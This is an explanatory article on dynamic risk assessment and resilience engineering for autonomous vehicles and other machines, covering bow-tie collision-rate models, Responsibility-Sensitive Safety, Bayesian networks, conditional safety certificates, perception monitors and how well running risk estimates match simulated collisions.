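# Dynamic risk assessment and resilience engineering for autonomous systems

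## What are dynamic risk assessment and resilience engineering?

Dynamic risk assessment is re-estimating a system's risk while it operates, using current observations of the system and its surroundings. Resilience engineering is the study and design of how organisations, people and machines keep working when something unexpected happens. Both fields apply to autonomous systems, such as cars, ships, aircraft and software agents that work for long periods without a person at the controls. Authorities and manufacturers usually approve these systems based on a design-time assessment, a risk estimate that engineers make before the system enters service and do not update afterwards.

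A fixed risk estimate doesn't reflect changes in risk during operation. Suppose an automated car makes a one-hour trip. The road is dry for the first 40 minutes, then rain reduces the tyres' grip, and for the last five minutes dirt and spray also block one of the cameras. Suppose, with invented numbers, that serious collisions happen at a rate of 1 per million hours on the dry road, 3 in the rain and 15 with the camera blocked. The average over the hour is about 2.7 per million hours. This is more than two and a half times the true rate on the dry road, slightly below the true rate in the rain, and less than a fifth of the true rate once the camera is blocked.

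Engineers can remove the dangerous part of this error by always assuming the worst, but the car must then drive on dry, empty streets as cautiously as if a camera were covered. Weiss and Trapp (2019) argued in *Towards Dynamic Safety Management for Autonomous Systems* that such worst-case assumptions would make it impossible to develop autonomous systems at reasonable cost. In *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024) likewise aim mainly to improve performance, with safety as a required condition. Part of the case for dynamic risk assessment is therefore economic. But a car that replaces a fixed safety margin with a running estimate of risk depends on that estimate being right.

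### Basic terms

Risk combines how often a harmful event is likely to happen with how severe it would be. *ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021), a framework for estimating the risk of autonomous systems as they run, multiplies the two. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as approaching an obstacle too fast. A barrier is anything, technical or human, that can stop a hazard from leading to harm.

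In Hartsell and colleagues' driving example, the hazard is an obstruction in the road and the last barrier is an emergency braking system that can override the car's main controller. The braking is less likely to succeed in heavier rain and does not work at all if the radar fails. When this barrier weakens, the car's risk rises even if it meets no more obstacles than before. The framework tracks such changes using the faults currently present, the state of the environment and the outputs of runtime monitors. A runtime monitor is software that checks a running system for faults, unfamiliar inputs or broken assumptions.

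The risk a fault poses also depends on the situation. A covered side camera matters a good deal when a car is about to change lanes but very little when it is stopped in traffic. Schneider and colleagues therefore want a system to judge a detected fault by its risk in the current situation, whereas older designs might respond the same way everywhere.

Designers also set outer limits through the operational design domain, the set of conditions they built the system for, such as types of road, speeds and weather. A car is either inside or outside this domain, but its risk varies continuously, so moderate rain may be well within the domain and still triple the risk. When the system cannot safely continue, it should enter a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is often a stop. Some risk remains in this state, since another vehicle can still hit a car that has stopped in a motorway lane.

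Who has to act at that moment depends on the level of automation, which for road vehicles is usually defined by the standard SAE J3016. At levels 1 and 2, the driver must supervise continuously. At level 3, the driver may look away but must be ready for a takeover, which means resuming control when the system issues a request. Schneider and colleagues note that many people doubt whether this works in practice, because a driver may need more time to regain awareness of the situation than today's sensors can provide. At levels 4 and 5, no driver is on standby, and the vehicle has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. Staff elsewhere may still provide remote assistance, which means giving the vehicle information or advice while it continues to drive itself.

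An assurance case is the document that ties these pieces together for whoever approves the system. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. The computer scientist John Rushby divided it into claims, evidence and argument. Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, also proposed writing parts of it as theorems of the form

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

which means that under the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ the system S provably meets the requirement R. One assumption might be that at least three of a car's four cameras have a clear view. Once engineers have written that down, software can check it during the trip. If dirt covers two of the cameras, the assumption is false and the argument no longer supports the claim, although an accident need not follow, because the car may not need either of those cameras just then. Rushby accordingly allowed for responses that range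 from logging the violation to starting a recovery.

### Three timescales

The risk of an autonomous system changes at very different speeds, and so does the information about it.

Within seconds, the distance to the car ahead can change, rain can start, a sensor can fail, or the person at the wheel can stop watching. Hartsell and colleagues point out that control systems of this kind often have deadlines of tens of milliseconds, so any risk calculation must require little computation. The questions at this timescale are how a machine can calculate its own risk, how accurate the result is and what the machine should do with it. They also include how well people supervise automation and take over from it, and whether a continuously updated risk estimate can include their alertness or workload.

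Service records, which accumulate over months, cover collisions, near misses and the effects of software updates. They can reveal errors that no sensor on the car would find. For example, if engineers believed that the emergency braking fails once in a thousand attempts and it really fails once in a hundred, the running estimate of risk will be too low on every trip, however good the sensors are. Using these records requires deciding how much experience is needed to revise the estimate for a whole fleet, and which measurements would show that a claim in the assurance case is no longer true. Regulators need to decide which of these records operators must report.

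An organisation's ability to cope changes even more slowly, and the change is harder to see. Experienced staff leave, or a control room takes on more vehicles for each person on shift. Researchers use "adaptive capacity" for the ability to change how work is done when conditions exceed the plan, and "saturation" for the point at which demands use up the capacity to respond. Questions at this timescale include what makes people good at handling surprises and how many people a service needs, though a shortage of remote staff may first become apparent within minutes, when many driverless cars need help at once. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, recommend setting resilience requirements for the whole mobility service, including roadside sensors and cloud systems, before dividing them among the components.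 They also want an assurance case to address separately whether a vehicle is trustworthy enough to deploy and whether it will remain so as its environment and the threats to it change.

AI agents that work on computers have versions of all three timescales, but how far methods developed for vehicles apply to them is an open question.

### Where the two fields came from

Nuclear engineers dealt with outdated risk estimates long before there were fleets of automated cars. A probabilistic safety assessment estimates how often serious damage would occur at a reactor, based on how often faults occur and how likely safety systems are to fail. Many operators keep a "living" assessment, which they revise as the plant's design, its procedures or their understanding of it changes. A risk monitor applies that living model to the plant's current state, for instance with one pump out for maintenance.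 According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *CSNI Technical Opinion Papers* (2005), the first risk monitors went into operation in 1988, and there were more than 110 by the end of 2003.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Living probabilistic safety assessment* (1999) distinguishes two kinds of change. Staff reconfigure the monitor daily, or as often as needed, to match the equipment in service. Analysts update the underlying model less often, along with the living assessment. The document also gives an example of why an old assessment may not be fit for real-time use. In a reactor with three steam generators, analysts commonly assign every tube rupture to one of them. The total frequency is correct, but the chosen generator has three times its proper share and the other two have none, which distorts the ranking of components by importance. The average over the car's trip has the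 same problem.

An inspection of the Torness nuclear power station in Britain in November 2022 found all three timescales in use. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Torness* (2023) records that operators used a risk monitor every day to comply with operating rules and plan maintenance. The inspector found them experienced and confident and gave the station a green rating. However, because of known software faults, the newest version of the plant's risk model was not used for decisions, and the daily calculations ran on an older one. The inspector also pressed for enough qualified people to support the software until the station closes, since equipment fails more often as a plant ages and the monitor will be needed more.

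Chemical and process engineers reached a similar idea through accident statistics. In *Dynamic risk assessment using failure assessment and Bayesian theory*, Kalantarnia, Khan and Hawboldt (2009) built on 2006 work by Meel and Seider. They used near misses to revise the failure probabilities of safety systems with Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability given new evidence. In their case study of a hazardous chemical tank, the updated failure frequency moved well away from the conventional estimate over the life of the unit. In *Dynamic risk analysis using bow-tie approach*, Khakzad, Khan and Amyotte (2012) applied the same kind of updating to bow-tie diagrams, which run from threats through barriers to a loss of control and its consequences. They recalculated the probabilities of the initiating failures as physical quantities such as pressure changed, and updated the barriers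 periodically with new data. Hartsell and colleagues later used bow-ties in driving simulations, with runtime monitors supplying part of the data.

Rushby came from software certification and was less concerned with numbers. He had called for "just-in-time" certification in 2007, and his 2008 paper described how some of the checking could move from approval to operation. He acknowledged that this approach had limits. On 1 August 2005, a Boeing 777 near Perth, Australia, went through a series of wild excursions because the unit feeding motion data to its autopilot had restarted with two faulty accelerometers. The restart software was designed for at most one. Rushby did not think a monitor could have tested that assumption directly, because faulty components are often hard to detect. He suggested instead recording how software behaves in tests and raising an alarm when it behaves differently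 in service.

Resilience engineering developed over the same years among researchers who studied accidents and the work of operators. The preface to *Safety-II in Practice*, written in 2016, traces the first noted use of the term to a presentation David Woods made for NASA in 2000, after a series of space exploration accidents. Erik Hollnagel was exploring related ideas by 2001. Experts first met in Söderköping, Sweden, in October 2004, and the founding book followed in 2006. In its prologue, Woods and Hollnagel complained that hindsight had nearly always dominated efforts to improve safety, since companies mostly act to prevent a repeat of the last accident.

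### Modelled risk and surprise

The two fields differ most over events that nobody has modelled. A risk calculation covers only the threats and barriers in its model, even if it is repeated ten times a second. In slides comparing traditional safety practice with resilience engineering, Hollnagel (2010) described the traditional belief that analysts can find all possible risks by working out how components fail and how those failures combine. Resilience engineers hold that many accidents come from unexpected combinations of ordinary variation in performance, which no list of component failures would include.

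One of Rushby's cases fits that description well. On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flamed out over Europe with plenty of fuel still in other tanks. Both computers that controlled the pumping of fuel between tanks had known faults but met the minimum requirements for flight. The one the system had selected as healthier could not send its commands, and the backup did not start because the computers had not both reported failure. The crew found the empty tanks, declared an emergency and landed at Amsterdam. Rushby observed that a simple monitor could have caught the problem, such as one requiring the pumps to run at least once an hour. But somebody has to think of that rule beforehand, so advocates of either field can cite the case in support.

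The two fields treat people differently. Risk analysts mostly represent a person by a human error probability, the estimated chance of failing at a defined task under stated conditions. The International Atomic Energy Agency lists the omission of human errors made before an accident as a defect of early reactor models. *Resilience Engineering* (Hollnagel, Woods and Leveson, 2006) describes people as constantly adjusting their work to conditions, with limited time and resources, and attributes both success and failure to those adjustments. A design that leaves operators no room to adjust may prevent some errors but also remove their means of recovery.

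Dynamic risk assessment and resilience engineering are less opposed than they may seem. Hollnagel and Rigaud (2006), in *Proceedings of the second resilience engineering symposium*, list the ability to "monitor and revise risk models" among the aims of resilience engineering. Rushby turned to conditions that designers had not anticipated, and cited the resilience engineering book in doing so. He argued that conventional assurance had become so effective that accidents now seldom happen under anticipated conditions.

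The two do conflict in machines that act on their own estimate of what is going on. On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a major upset. The aircraft was actually rolling at more than 40 degrees per second, but its display software treated that rate as implausible and triggered a reset, which blanked the screens while the pilots needed them.

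## How can a machine estimate its own risk while it runs?

A machine that estimates its own risk repeats a short cycle in which software collects measurements, works out what they mean for safety, chooses a response and carries it out. Software engineers call this cycle MAPE-K, for monitor, analyse, plan and execute, with a store of knowledge (the K) that all four steps share. Schneider and colleagues, at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering in Germany, built their scheme of "dynamic risk management" around it. In their scheme, the knowledge consists mostly of safety models, which engineers prepare before operation and the machine evaluates as it runs.

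Hartsell and colleagues simulated one full cycle of this kind with an underwater vehicle. The vehicle was following a pipeline when one of its six thrusters dropped to 60% efficiency. A neural network detected the loss, and the estimated likelihood of a collision rose to 0.25. Fault-handling software then redistributed the work among the thrusters, and the estimate fell to 0.15.

### The situation and the system

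The analysis step has two parts. Schneider and colleagues reserve the term "dynamic risk assessment" for the first, which assesses how dangerous the current situation is. The second, "dynamic capability assessment", assesses what the system can currently do safely, given its faults, available resources, the weather and the help it gets from other systems.

If a side camera is covered, the capability assessment gives the same result during a lane change as in stationary traffic. Only the situation assessment differs. The situation assessment treats the car as a black box and estimates how likely and how severe an accident would be if the car behaved wrongly at that moment. The planning step needs both results to decide whether the car can continue, should slow down or must stop.

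Some information belongs to both halves. If fog makes a camera's output uncertain, engineers can record this as a reduced capability or as a more dangerous situation. The system will drive too slowly if it counts the fog twice, and too fast if neither half counts it. Schneider and colleagues say only that designers must divide the overlap carefully.

Engineers can build the scheme's capability checks from simple logic and develop them to existing safety standards. Its risk prediction may rely on learned models, and whether these can be made equally dependable is an open research question. The scheme therefore keeps a simple, conventionally engineered protection as its last layer. Ideally, the layers above it work well enough that it rarely has to act.

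### Turning a bow-tie into a number

ReSonAte, the framework of Hartsell and colleagues, calculates a collision rate from a bow-tie diagram. Their driving example has two threats, a pedestrian crossing the road and another vehicle in the car's path. The first barrier is the car's main controller, a neural network that steers and sets the speed from camera images. It is a prevention barrier because it should slow the car before control of the hazard is lost. If it fails, the top event occurs, and the car approaches an obstruction at an unsafe speed. Emergency braking is then the recovery barrier, and if it fails too, the consequence is a collision.

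Let s be the current state, made up of the faults present, the environment and the monitor readings. For a single threat the rate of the consequence is

R(consequence | s) = R(threat | s) × P(barrier 1 fails | s) × … × P(barrier n fails | s)

where R is a rate, such as events per minute, and P is a probability. Each threat can cause the top event by itself, so the software adds up their contributions:

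R(top event | s) = Σ over threats of [R(threat | s) × P(its prevention barriers all fail | s)]

It then multiplies this sum by the failure probabilities of the recovery barriers. To turn the resulting rate λ into the probability of at least one collision during a time t, ReSonAte treats collisions as a Poisson process, in which events occur independently at a given average rate:

P(at least one collision) = 1 − exp(−λt)

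The numbers in this example are invented, and the rates are much higher than on real roads to keep the arithmetic simple. Threats arise 0.7 times a minute in total. In good conditions, the controller handles 98% of them and emergency braking handles 95% of the rest. With a blurred camera and rain, these figures fall to 90% and 80%.

| | Good conditions | Blur and rain |
|---|---|---|
| Threats per minute | 0.7 | 0.7 |
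| Controller fails | 2% | 10% |
| Top events per minute | 0.014 | 0.07 |
| Emergency braking fails | 5% | 20% |
| Collisions per minute | 0.0007 | 0.014 |
| Probability of a collision in ten minutes | about 0.7% | about 13% |

In blur and rain, the success rates fall by only 8 and 15 percentage points, but the collision rate rises twentyfold because it is the product of two failure probabilities, which grow fivefold and fourfold. The car then collides as often as it approaches something too fast in good conditions.

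If conditions change during the ten minutes, the software has to add up the risk of each part. If blur and rain last two minutes and the other eight are good, the expected number of collisions is 0.0336 and the probability of at least one is about 3.3%.

Designers also give each event a severity class and each class a maximum acceptable rate. When the estimated rate exceeds the maximum, the corresponding claim in the assurance case no longer holds, and the machine can start a contingency plan, such as stopping the car or bringing the underwater vehicle to the surface. The severity class stays fixed during operation, so a collision at 15 km/h is treated as being as severe as one at 90 km/h.

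### What the multiplication assumes

Multiplying the failure probabilities is correct only if the barriers fail independently in a given state s. Rain that weakens both barriers causes no error if it is part of s, because both probabilities are then already those for rain. Errors come from shared causes that s leaves out, such as worn brake pads, which affect both the controller and the emergency system because they use the same brakes. Suppose worn pads make emergency braking fail in half of the cases where the controller has already failed, instead of one in five. The true collision rate in blur and rain is then 0.035 a minute, two and a half times the calculated rate.

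A similar error can arise when the software does not know which state the car is in and must average over the possible states. If good and bad conditions are equally likely, the average of the two collision rates is 0.00735 a minute. The general formula in Hartsell and colleagues' paper averages the top-event rate and the braking failures separately, then multiplies the two averages. This gives 0.00525, which is too low because both barriers are weak at the same times. The error did not affect their experiments because they gave the framework the exact environmental conditions.

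Bow-ties describe chains in which one event leads to the next, and ReSonAte lets paths join or split only at the top event, so complicated interactions do not fit. Bow-ties also suit continuous tasks poorly, such as keeping a car in its lane, because the threat does not arrive as a separate event. For these tasks, *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) uses the share of driving time a car spends in a scenario and the rate at which the dangerous behaviour occurs in that scenario.

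### Learning the probabilities from simulation

The risk estimate requires the probability that the controller fails under given conditions, such as a blurred left camera. Hartsell and colleagues measured this probability in simulation, one barrier at a time. To test how the controller handles slow or stopped vehicles, they ran 300 scenes, each with exactly one such vehicle and no other threat, and varied the weather and camera faults. The share of scenes that ended in the top event is an estimate of how often the barrier fails.

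With few scenes the raw share is unreliable, and it is zero if no failure happens to occur. They therefore used Laplace's rule of succession, which in effect adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the data. If the top event occurred in k of n scenes with a given condition, then

P(barrier succeeds | condition) = 1 − (k + 1)/(n + 2)

Four failures in 48 scenes with blur give an estimate of 1 − 5/50, or 90%. No failures in 48 scenes without blur give 98%, the highest estimate the rule allows for that many scenes. A barrier needs 9,998 scenes without a failure to reach 99.99%. Random sampling was enough for Hartsell and colleagues because their prototypes failed often. They note that a more mature system fails only in rare combinations of faults and bad conditions, and they leave the search for those combinations to future work.

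Combinations are a problem even with a prototype. The controller's success depended on seven variables: blur and occlusion in each of three cameras, which are yes-or-no values, and the reading of a monitor for unfamiliar images. The six yes-or-no values alone have 64 combinations, so 300 scenes would provide fewer than five for each. Hartsell and colleagues instead estimated the effect of each variable separately and combined the results. For n variables, and with the independence they assumed, Bayes' theorem gives

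P(success | s₁, …, sₙ) = P(success | s₁) × … × P(success | sₙ) ÷ P(success)ⁿ⁻¹

Suppose the controller succeeds in 96% of all scenes, in 90% of scenes with blur and in 92% of scenes with occlusion. Its estimated success rate in scenes with both is 0.90 × 0.92 ÷ 0.96, or about 86%.

This requires far less data, but it assumes that the variables occur independently, both overall and among the scenes in which the barrier succeeds. The assumption is a poor fit for cameras that back each other up, because the effect of blurring one depends on the state of the others. One blurred camera may hardly matter while the other two are clear, but three blurred cameras may leave the controller with almost no usable images. The formula can also give impossible values. If the barrier succeeds in 96% of scenes overall and in 98% of scenes with each of two favourable conditions, the estimated success rate when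 both are present is slightly above 100%.

A single percentage also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) estimated an object detector's performance separately for each combination of weather and light, using a large public set of driving images. The detector found 16,101 of 24,650 people overall, about 65%. In fog at dawn or dusk it found 5 of 22, which they estimate as 25%, the same as Laplace's rule gives. They also give each estimate an uncertainty, which with their settings is 2/(n + 2), where n is the number of people. This is 0.083 for the foggy images and 0.0001 for all images together. With only 22 people, the true figure could be 15% or 40%, but it is very unlikely to be 65%. ReSonAte has no such measure, and Hartsell and colleagues list confidence bounds as future work.

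### Monitors for unfamiliar images

Faults such as blur are easy to define. ReSonAte's occlusion monitor, for example, flags an image when connected black pixels fill more than 15% of it. Neural networks can also fail on sharp images that differ from their training images. Engineers call these out-of-distribution inputs.

To detect unfamiliar images, Hartsell and colleagues trained a second network to compress and reconstruct camera images, using 6,000 images from clear and rainy simulated scenes. The network reconstructs familiar scenes well but does badly on unfamiliar ones, such as scenes that are much too bright. The monitor uses the reconstruction errors to calculate a running score that grows as evidence of unfamiliar images accumulates. The researchers then fitted an S-shaped curve that converts the score into the controller's probability of success, which enters the bow-tie with the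 probabilities for blur and occlusion.

The monitor produces only a score, and the car converts it to a risk estimate using the curve, which reflects how often the controller failed at each score in the simulated scenes. If a different kind of unfamiliar scene, such as a flooded street, gets the same score as a bright one, the car will use the same failure probability for both, even if the controller handles floods worse than glare.

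### Three other designs

Other designs take different inputs and make different assumptions, and most of them do not produce a collision rate at all.

| Design | Inputs | Output | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bow-tie (ReSonAte) | Threat rates, faults, weather, monitor readings | Collisions per minute | Barriers fail independently in a given state |
| Physical criterion: time to collision | Positions and motion of road users | Seconds until predicted contact | Everyone moves as predicted |
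| Physical criterion: Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | Positions, speeds, limits on response time and acceleration | Safe or dangerous, with a required response | Others stay within the limits |
| Bayesian network (SINADRA) | Motion, road layout, weather, traffic rules | Risk class of a planned behaviour | The links and probabilities in the network are right |
| Conditional safety certificates (ConSerts) | Guarantees from other machines, yes-or-no checks | Operations that are permitted | Designers foresaw the relevant cases |

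The oldest physical criterion is time to collision, which *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces to work by Hayward in 1972. It is the time until two road users touch if both move as a motion model predicts, and it is infinite if the model predicts no contact. For two cars in one lane at constant speeds, it is the gap divided by the difference in speed. If a car travelling at 20 m/s is 30 m behind one travelling at 14 m/s, the time to collision is five seconds.

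Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2021), in *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving*, reviewed many such measures. They found that time to collision works well for cars following one another but much less well at junctions. A simple model rarely predicts that two cars heading for the same spot will reach it at exactly the same moment, so the time to collision is often infinite. Other measures fill some of the gaps. Worst time to collision considers every path that both road users could take, and time to brake is the time left before the car must start braking. Time to collision also doesn't measure how severe the collision would be. The crash index adds this by multiplying a variant of time to collision by an estimate of severity based on speed.

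Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) starts from a worst case. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed it at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance technology. They begin by ruling out absolute safety, since a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot prevent its neighbours from driving into it. What they want to guarantee is that the car never causes an accident. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

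d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + ρ a)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time of the rear car and a is the most it may accelerate during that time. It then brakes at b_min or harder, and the front car brakes at no more than b_max. The first two terms are the distance that the rear car covers before it responds, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the front car.

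Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 s, a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 m/s² (again invented values). The safe distance is about 40 m. If the cars are 10 m apart, the situation is dangerous under RSS, although the time to collision is infinite because their speeds are equal.

In a dangerous situation, the rear car must keep to the acceleration limit during its response time and then brake at b_min or harder until the distance is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this never hits the car ahead, provided the car ahead does not reverse or brake harder than b_max. With several cars nearby, the software calculates a limit for each and obeys the strictest. The guarantee depends on the chosen values. A very high b_max makes the assumption safer, but at the extreme the car must assume that every vehicle ahead could stop instantly,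 which increases the distance to 65 m in this example. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulation to settle the values.

Schneider and colleagues point out that human drivers break the RSS rules quite often, so a car that follows the rules with fixed values may drive too cautiously. They suggest adjusting the values during the trip. If the car could establish that its brakes will deliver 6 m/s² on the current road surface, the safe distance in the example would fall from 40 m to 22 m. If that estimate were wrong and the brakes delivered only 4 m/s², the car would be 18 m too close and the proof would no longer apply.

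**Bayesian networks.** A simple motion model predicts no collision with a person standing still at the kerb, but a human driver would notice the zebra crossing and the bus waiting on the other side. In *SINADRA* (2020), Reich and Trapp introduced a framework of the same name to bring this kind of knowledge into the calculation. A later paper on the same project, *Towards a Software Component to Perform Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment* (2021), contrasts the framework with techniques that predict what others will do only from how they are moving.

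SINADRA uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes' values, and the probability of any complete situation is the product of the matching table entries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a waiting pedestrian steps out within the next few seconds with a probability of 30% at a crossing and 1% elsewhere. If the map and camera data together give an 80% probability of a crossing, the network calculates 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 1%, or about 24%, so the car does not have to decide first whether there is a crossing.

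SINADRA uses such probabilities to assign a risk class to a behaviour the car might perform, and the planner can adapt accordingly. How much this improves on physical criteria depends on whether the network's arrows and tables are correct. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* warns that simplified networks can misjudge risk when several variables depend on a common one, as in the worn-brakes problem. Designers can add a variable for the shared cause, but only if they think of it. Including every relevant variable takes a lot of work, though, and Herd and colleagues consider one network for a whole vehicle particularly difficult to build and maintain. They prefer a separate model for each component.

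**Conditional safety certificates.** Some machines have to work with others that their makers have never seen. Schneider, Trapp and colleagues (2021), in *WAP*, give the example of a baler, which a tractor pulls to press hay into bales. Modern balers can control the tractor's speed and steering. Nobody can analyse every pair of tractor and baler from different manufacturers in advance because there are too many, and the products on sale at the time worked only in fixed pairs.

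Under this scheme, each machine carries a ConSert, a certificate that experts check and issue before the machine enters service. It lists several guarantees and the conditions under which each holds. Some conditions are demands on other machines, for instance that the tractor will not accelerate by itself when stationary. Others are "runtime evidences", yes-or-no results of checks during operation, such as whether the machine is far from houses. A formula of ANDs and ORs connects the conditions to each guarantee.

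When the farmer couples the machines, the evaluation starts with those that depend on no others, such as a sensor on the front of the tractor. They determine their own guarantees and pass them upwards until the baling software, which is responsible for the whole combination, can work out what it may do. The example has three levels:

- With the strongest guarantee, all automatic functions are available everywhere.
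- With the middle one, they are available only in certain areas, or with restrictions.
- The default guarantee always holds, but it rules out automatic steering and moving off from a standstill.

The middle level exists because bystanders are common near houses and rare in open fields, so the same unexpected movement calls for stricter safety measures near houses. The baler could use satellite positioning and a map to determine where it is, but this check would itself have to be dependable.

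ConSerts are the easiest of these designs to certify because experts can inspect every condition and its consequences beforehand. However, each condition must be either true or false. A machine 501 m from the nearest house may get full automation while one at 499 m does not, and a sensor reading with 70% confidence must be converted to yes or no. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) criticises ConSerts for this and uses a Bayesian network instead.

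### When the perception software is wrong

All of these calculations depend on the output of the perception software. If a detector misses a pedestrian, the system cannot calculate a time to collision, and if it misreads a sign, a network's calculation will be valid but based on the wrong speed limit. Schneider and colleagues propose measuring perception uncertainty during operation and including it in both halves of the analysis. One existing tool, the uncertainty wrapper, estimates how likely a network's current output is to be wrong under conditions such as fog. The estimate for a single image is often so high that the car would react far too often, so researchers combine information from several moments.

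Arshadizadeh and colleagues treated a misread traffic sign as one of the failures a system can have. They simulated a platoon in which automated vehicles closely follow one with a human driver. A neural network reads the speed limit signs, and a second program, SafeML, compares each image with the training images of the sign that the network reported. SafeML measures the Wasserstein distance between them separately for red, green and blue. This distance is roughly the least change needed to turn one distribution of pixel values into the other. A statistical test then gives the probability of a distance that large if the image belonged with the training images. If that probability is 1% or less for any colour, SafeML marks the reading as unreliable.

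The mark goes into a Bayesian network together with the vehicle's speed, its distance from the vehicle ahead and the quality of its sensors. The network assigns probabilities to six states, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure". When speed and distance were normal and there was no mark, the probability of "fully safe" was 42% and that of "critical ML failure" was 4%. Adding the mark, with everything else still normal, raised the probability of "critical ML failure" to 54%, and the vehicle would switch to a simpler form of cruise control. Without SafeML, the network continued to rate the vehicle as safe when a misread sign made an illegal speed look legal.

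This shows that the mark can override reassuring readings from the other inputs, largely because of the probabilities that the designers gave it. It is less clear how often the mark is right, since the researchers concentrated on images that the sign reader had misread. Of the eight marked examples in their results, the sign reader had read two correctly, and the researchers acknowledge that SafeML also sometimes misses errors. They regard the false alarms as harmless because the vehicle only becomes more cautious, but a platoon that keeps leaving its normal mode loses some of the fuel and road space that platooning is meant to save.

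*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) combines three sources of uncertainty for an object detector in a self-parking car. The first is whether the training data covered the relevant scenes. The second is the detector's own uncertainty, measured by randomly switching off parts of its neural network and observing how much its answers vary. The third is the environment, including rain, fog, light and the car's speed.

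To connect the three, they began with a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, and drew a fault tree, a diagram of the events that could cause it. They then converted the tree into a Bayesian network, with each event as a variable and the tree's AND and OR gates as probability tables. While the car is parking, its sensors supply the current weather and light, and the network calculates how much confidence the safety argument for the detector deserves at that moment and how uncertain that figure is.

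The output is confidence in a claim, so it can replace a collision rate in a bow-tie only after a further step relates confidence to failures. The software is a proof of concept, and experts set most of the initial probabilities, which simulation or operating data can later refine. Some of the measured inputs are also crude. For example, the score for training data is the share of images that show relevant scenes, so a thousand nearly identical pictures of one foggy car park would raise it as much as a thousand pictures of different relevant scenes.

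## How accurate are running risk estimates, and how should a system act on them?

Hartsell and colleagues tested ReSonAte in CARLA, a driving simulator, by comparing its estimated collision rates with the collisions that occurred. They generated 46 scenes with random amounts of cloud, rain and standing water, and made some harder with excessive brightness or with blurred or partly covered cameras. The car drove for one minute at a time while the framework continually updated its estimate. Over 608 runs, the car averaged 0.829 collisions a minute.

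### Scoring the simulated runs

A single run reveals little about whether an estimate was right, because a car with a true rate of 0.8 collisions a minute gets through 45% of its minutes without one. Hartsell and colleagues therefore calculated a likelihood, the probability that the estimates gave to the outcomes of all the runs together. Under the Poisson assumption, a run with k collisions and an estimated rate λ has the probability λᵏe^(−λ)/k!. Suppose a run ends without a collision. An estimate of 0.2 gave that outcome a probability of 82%, while a fixed rate of 0.829 gives it 44%. Multiplying 608 such probabilities produces an extremely small number, so statisticians add their logarithms instead:

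log likelihood = Σ over runs of (k ln λ − λ − ln k!)

The changing estimate had a log-likelihood of −709.8, compared with −740.7 for a fixed rate of 0.829, and higher values are better. Hartsell and colleagues call the gap of 30.9 a "likelihood ratio", but it is the logarithm of that ratio, which is e^30.9, or about 26 trillion. The ratio is so large because it combines 608 runs. On average, the changing estimate made the outcome of a run only about 5% more probable than the fixed rate did. The estimate almost certainly contains real information about risk, but most of what happened in any one minute was still chance.

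The comparison favoured the fixed rate in one way, because the researchers calculated it from the collisions in these same runs. No other fixed rate could have scored better, and an engineer would not have known this one beforehand. But a fixed rate does not vary with the weather, so a table with one rate for dry scenes and another for wet ones would have been a stronger baseline.

Estimated collision rates are calibrated if they match observed rates, so that minutes with an estimated rate of 0.5 have half a collision each on average. When Hartsell and colleagues grouped the runs by estimated rate, the match was close up to about one collision per minute. Above that, the framework overestimated the collision rate, though scenes with higher estimates still tended to have more collisions. That ordering is enough for a car that only has to choose the safer of two routes, but a car that stops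 whenever its risk exceeds a limit also needs accurate values, and overestimation will make it stop too often.

The risk calculation took only 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that supply its inputs lengthened the car's processing cycle from 0.024 to about 0.22 seconds and raised graphics memory use from 47% to 87%, on a desktop computer with four graphics cards. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 30 cm during the shorter cycle and 3 m during the longer one. The researchers also smoothed the estimates with a moving average over 20 values, which would span more than four seconds at the slower rate. In one scene, they made the camera images too bright at 27 seconds and the car crashed at 38, so a delay of a few seconds would have used up a good part of the 11 seconds available to respond.

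### From the simulator to the road

A rate of 0.829 a minute means a collision every 72 seconds on average. Real cars go months or years without one, and their collisions often come from combinations of conditions that a few hundred simulated scenes may not contain. The CARLA runs therefore do not show whether the estimates are still calibrated at rates of one or three collisions per million hours. Checking this directly would take millions of hours of driving in each kind of weather.

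Hartsell and colleagues also gave the framework the exact weather, which a real car has to infer from its own sensors. They had not yet checked the underwater vehicle's estimates against large numbers of runs. Its estimated likelihood of collision fell from 0.25 to 0.15 after a repair, which shows how the framework responds to a repair, but without that check we can't tell whether either figure was right.

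Calibration becomes harder to check once a car acts on its estimates. If it slows down whenever the estimated collision rate is high, it will have fewer collisions than estimated, so the estimates will look too high even if they were correct for the original speed.

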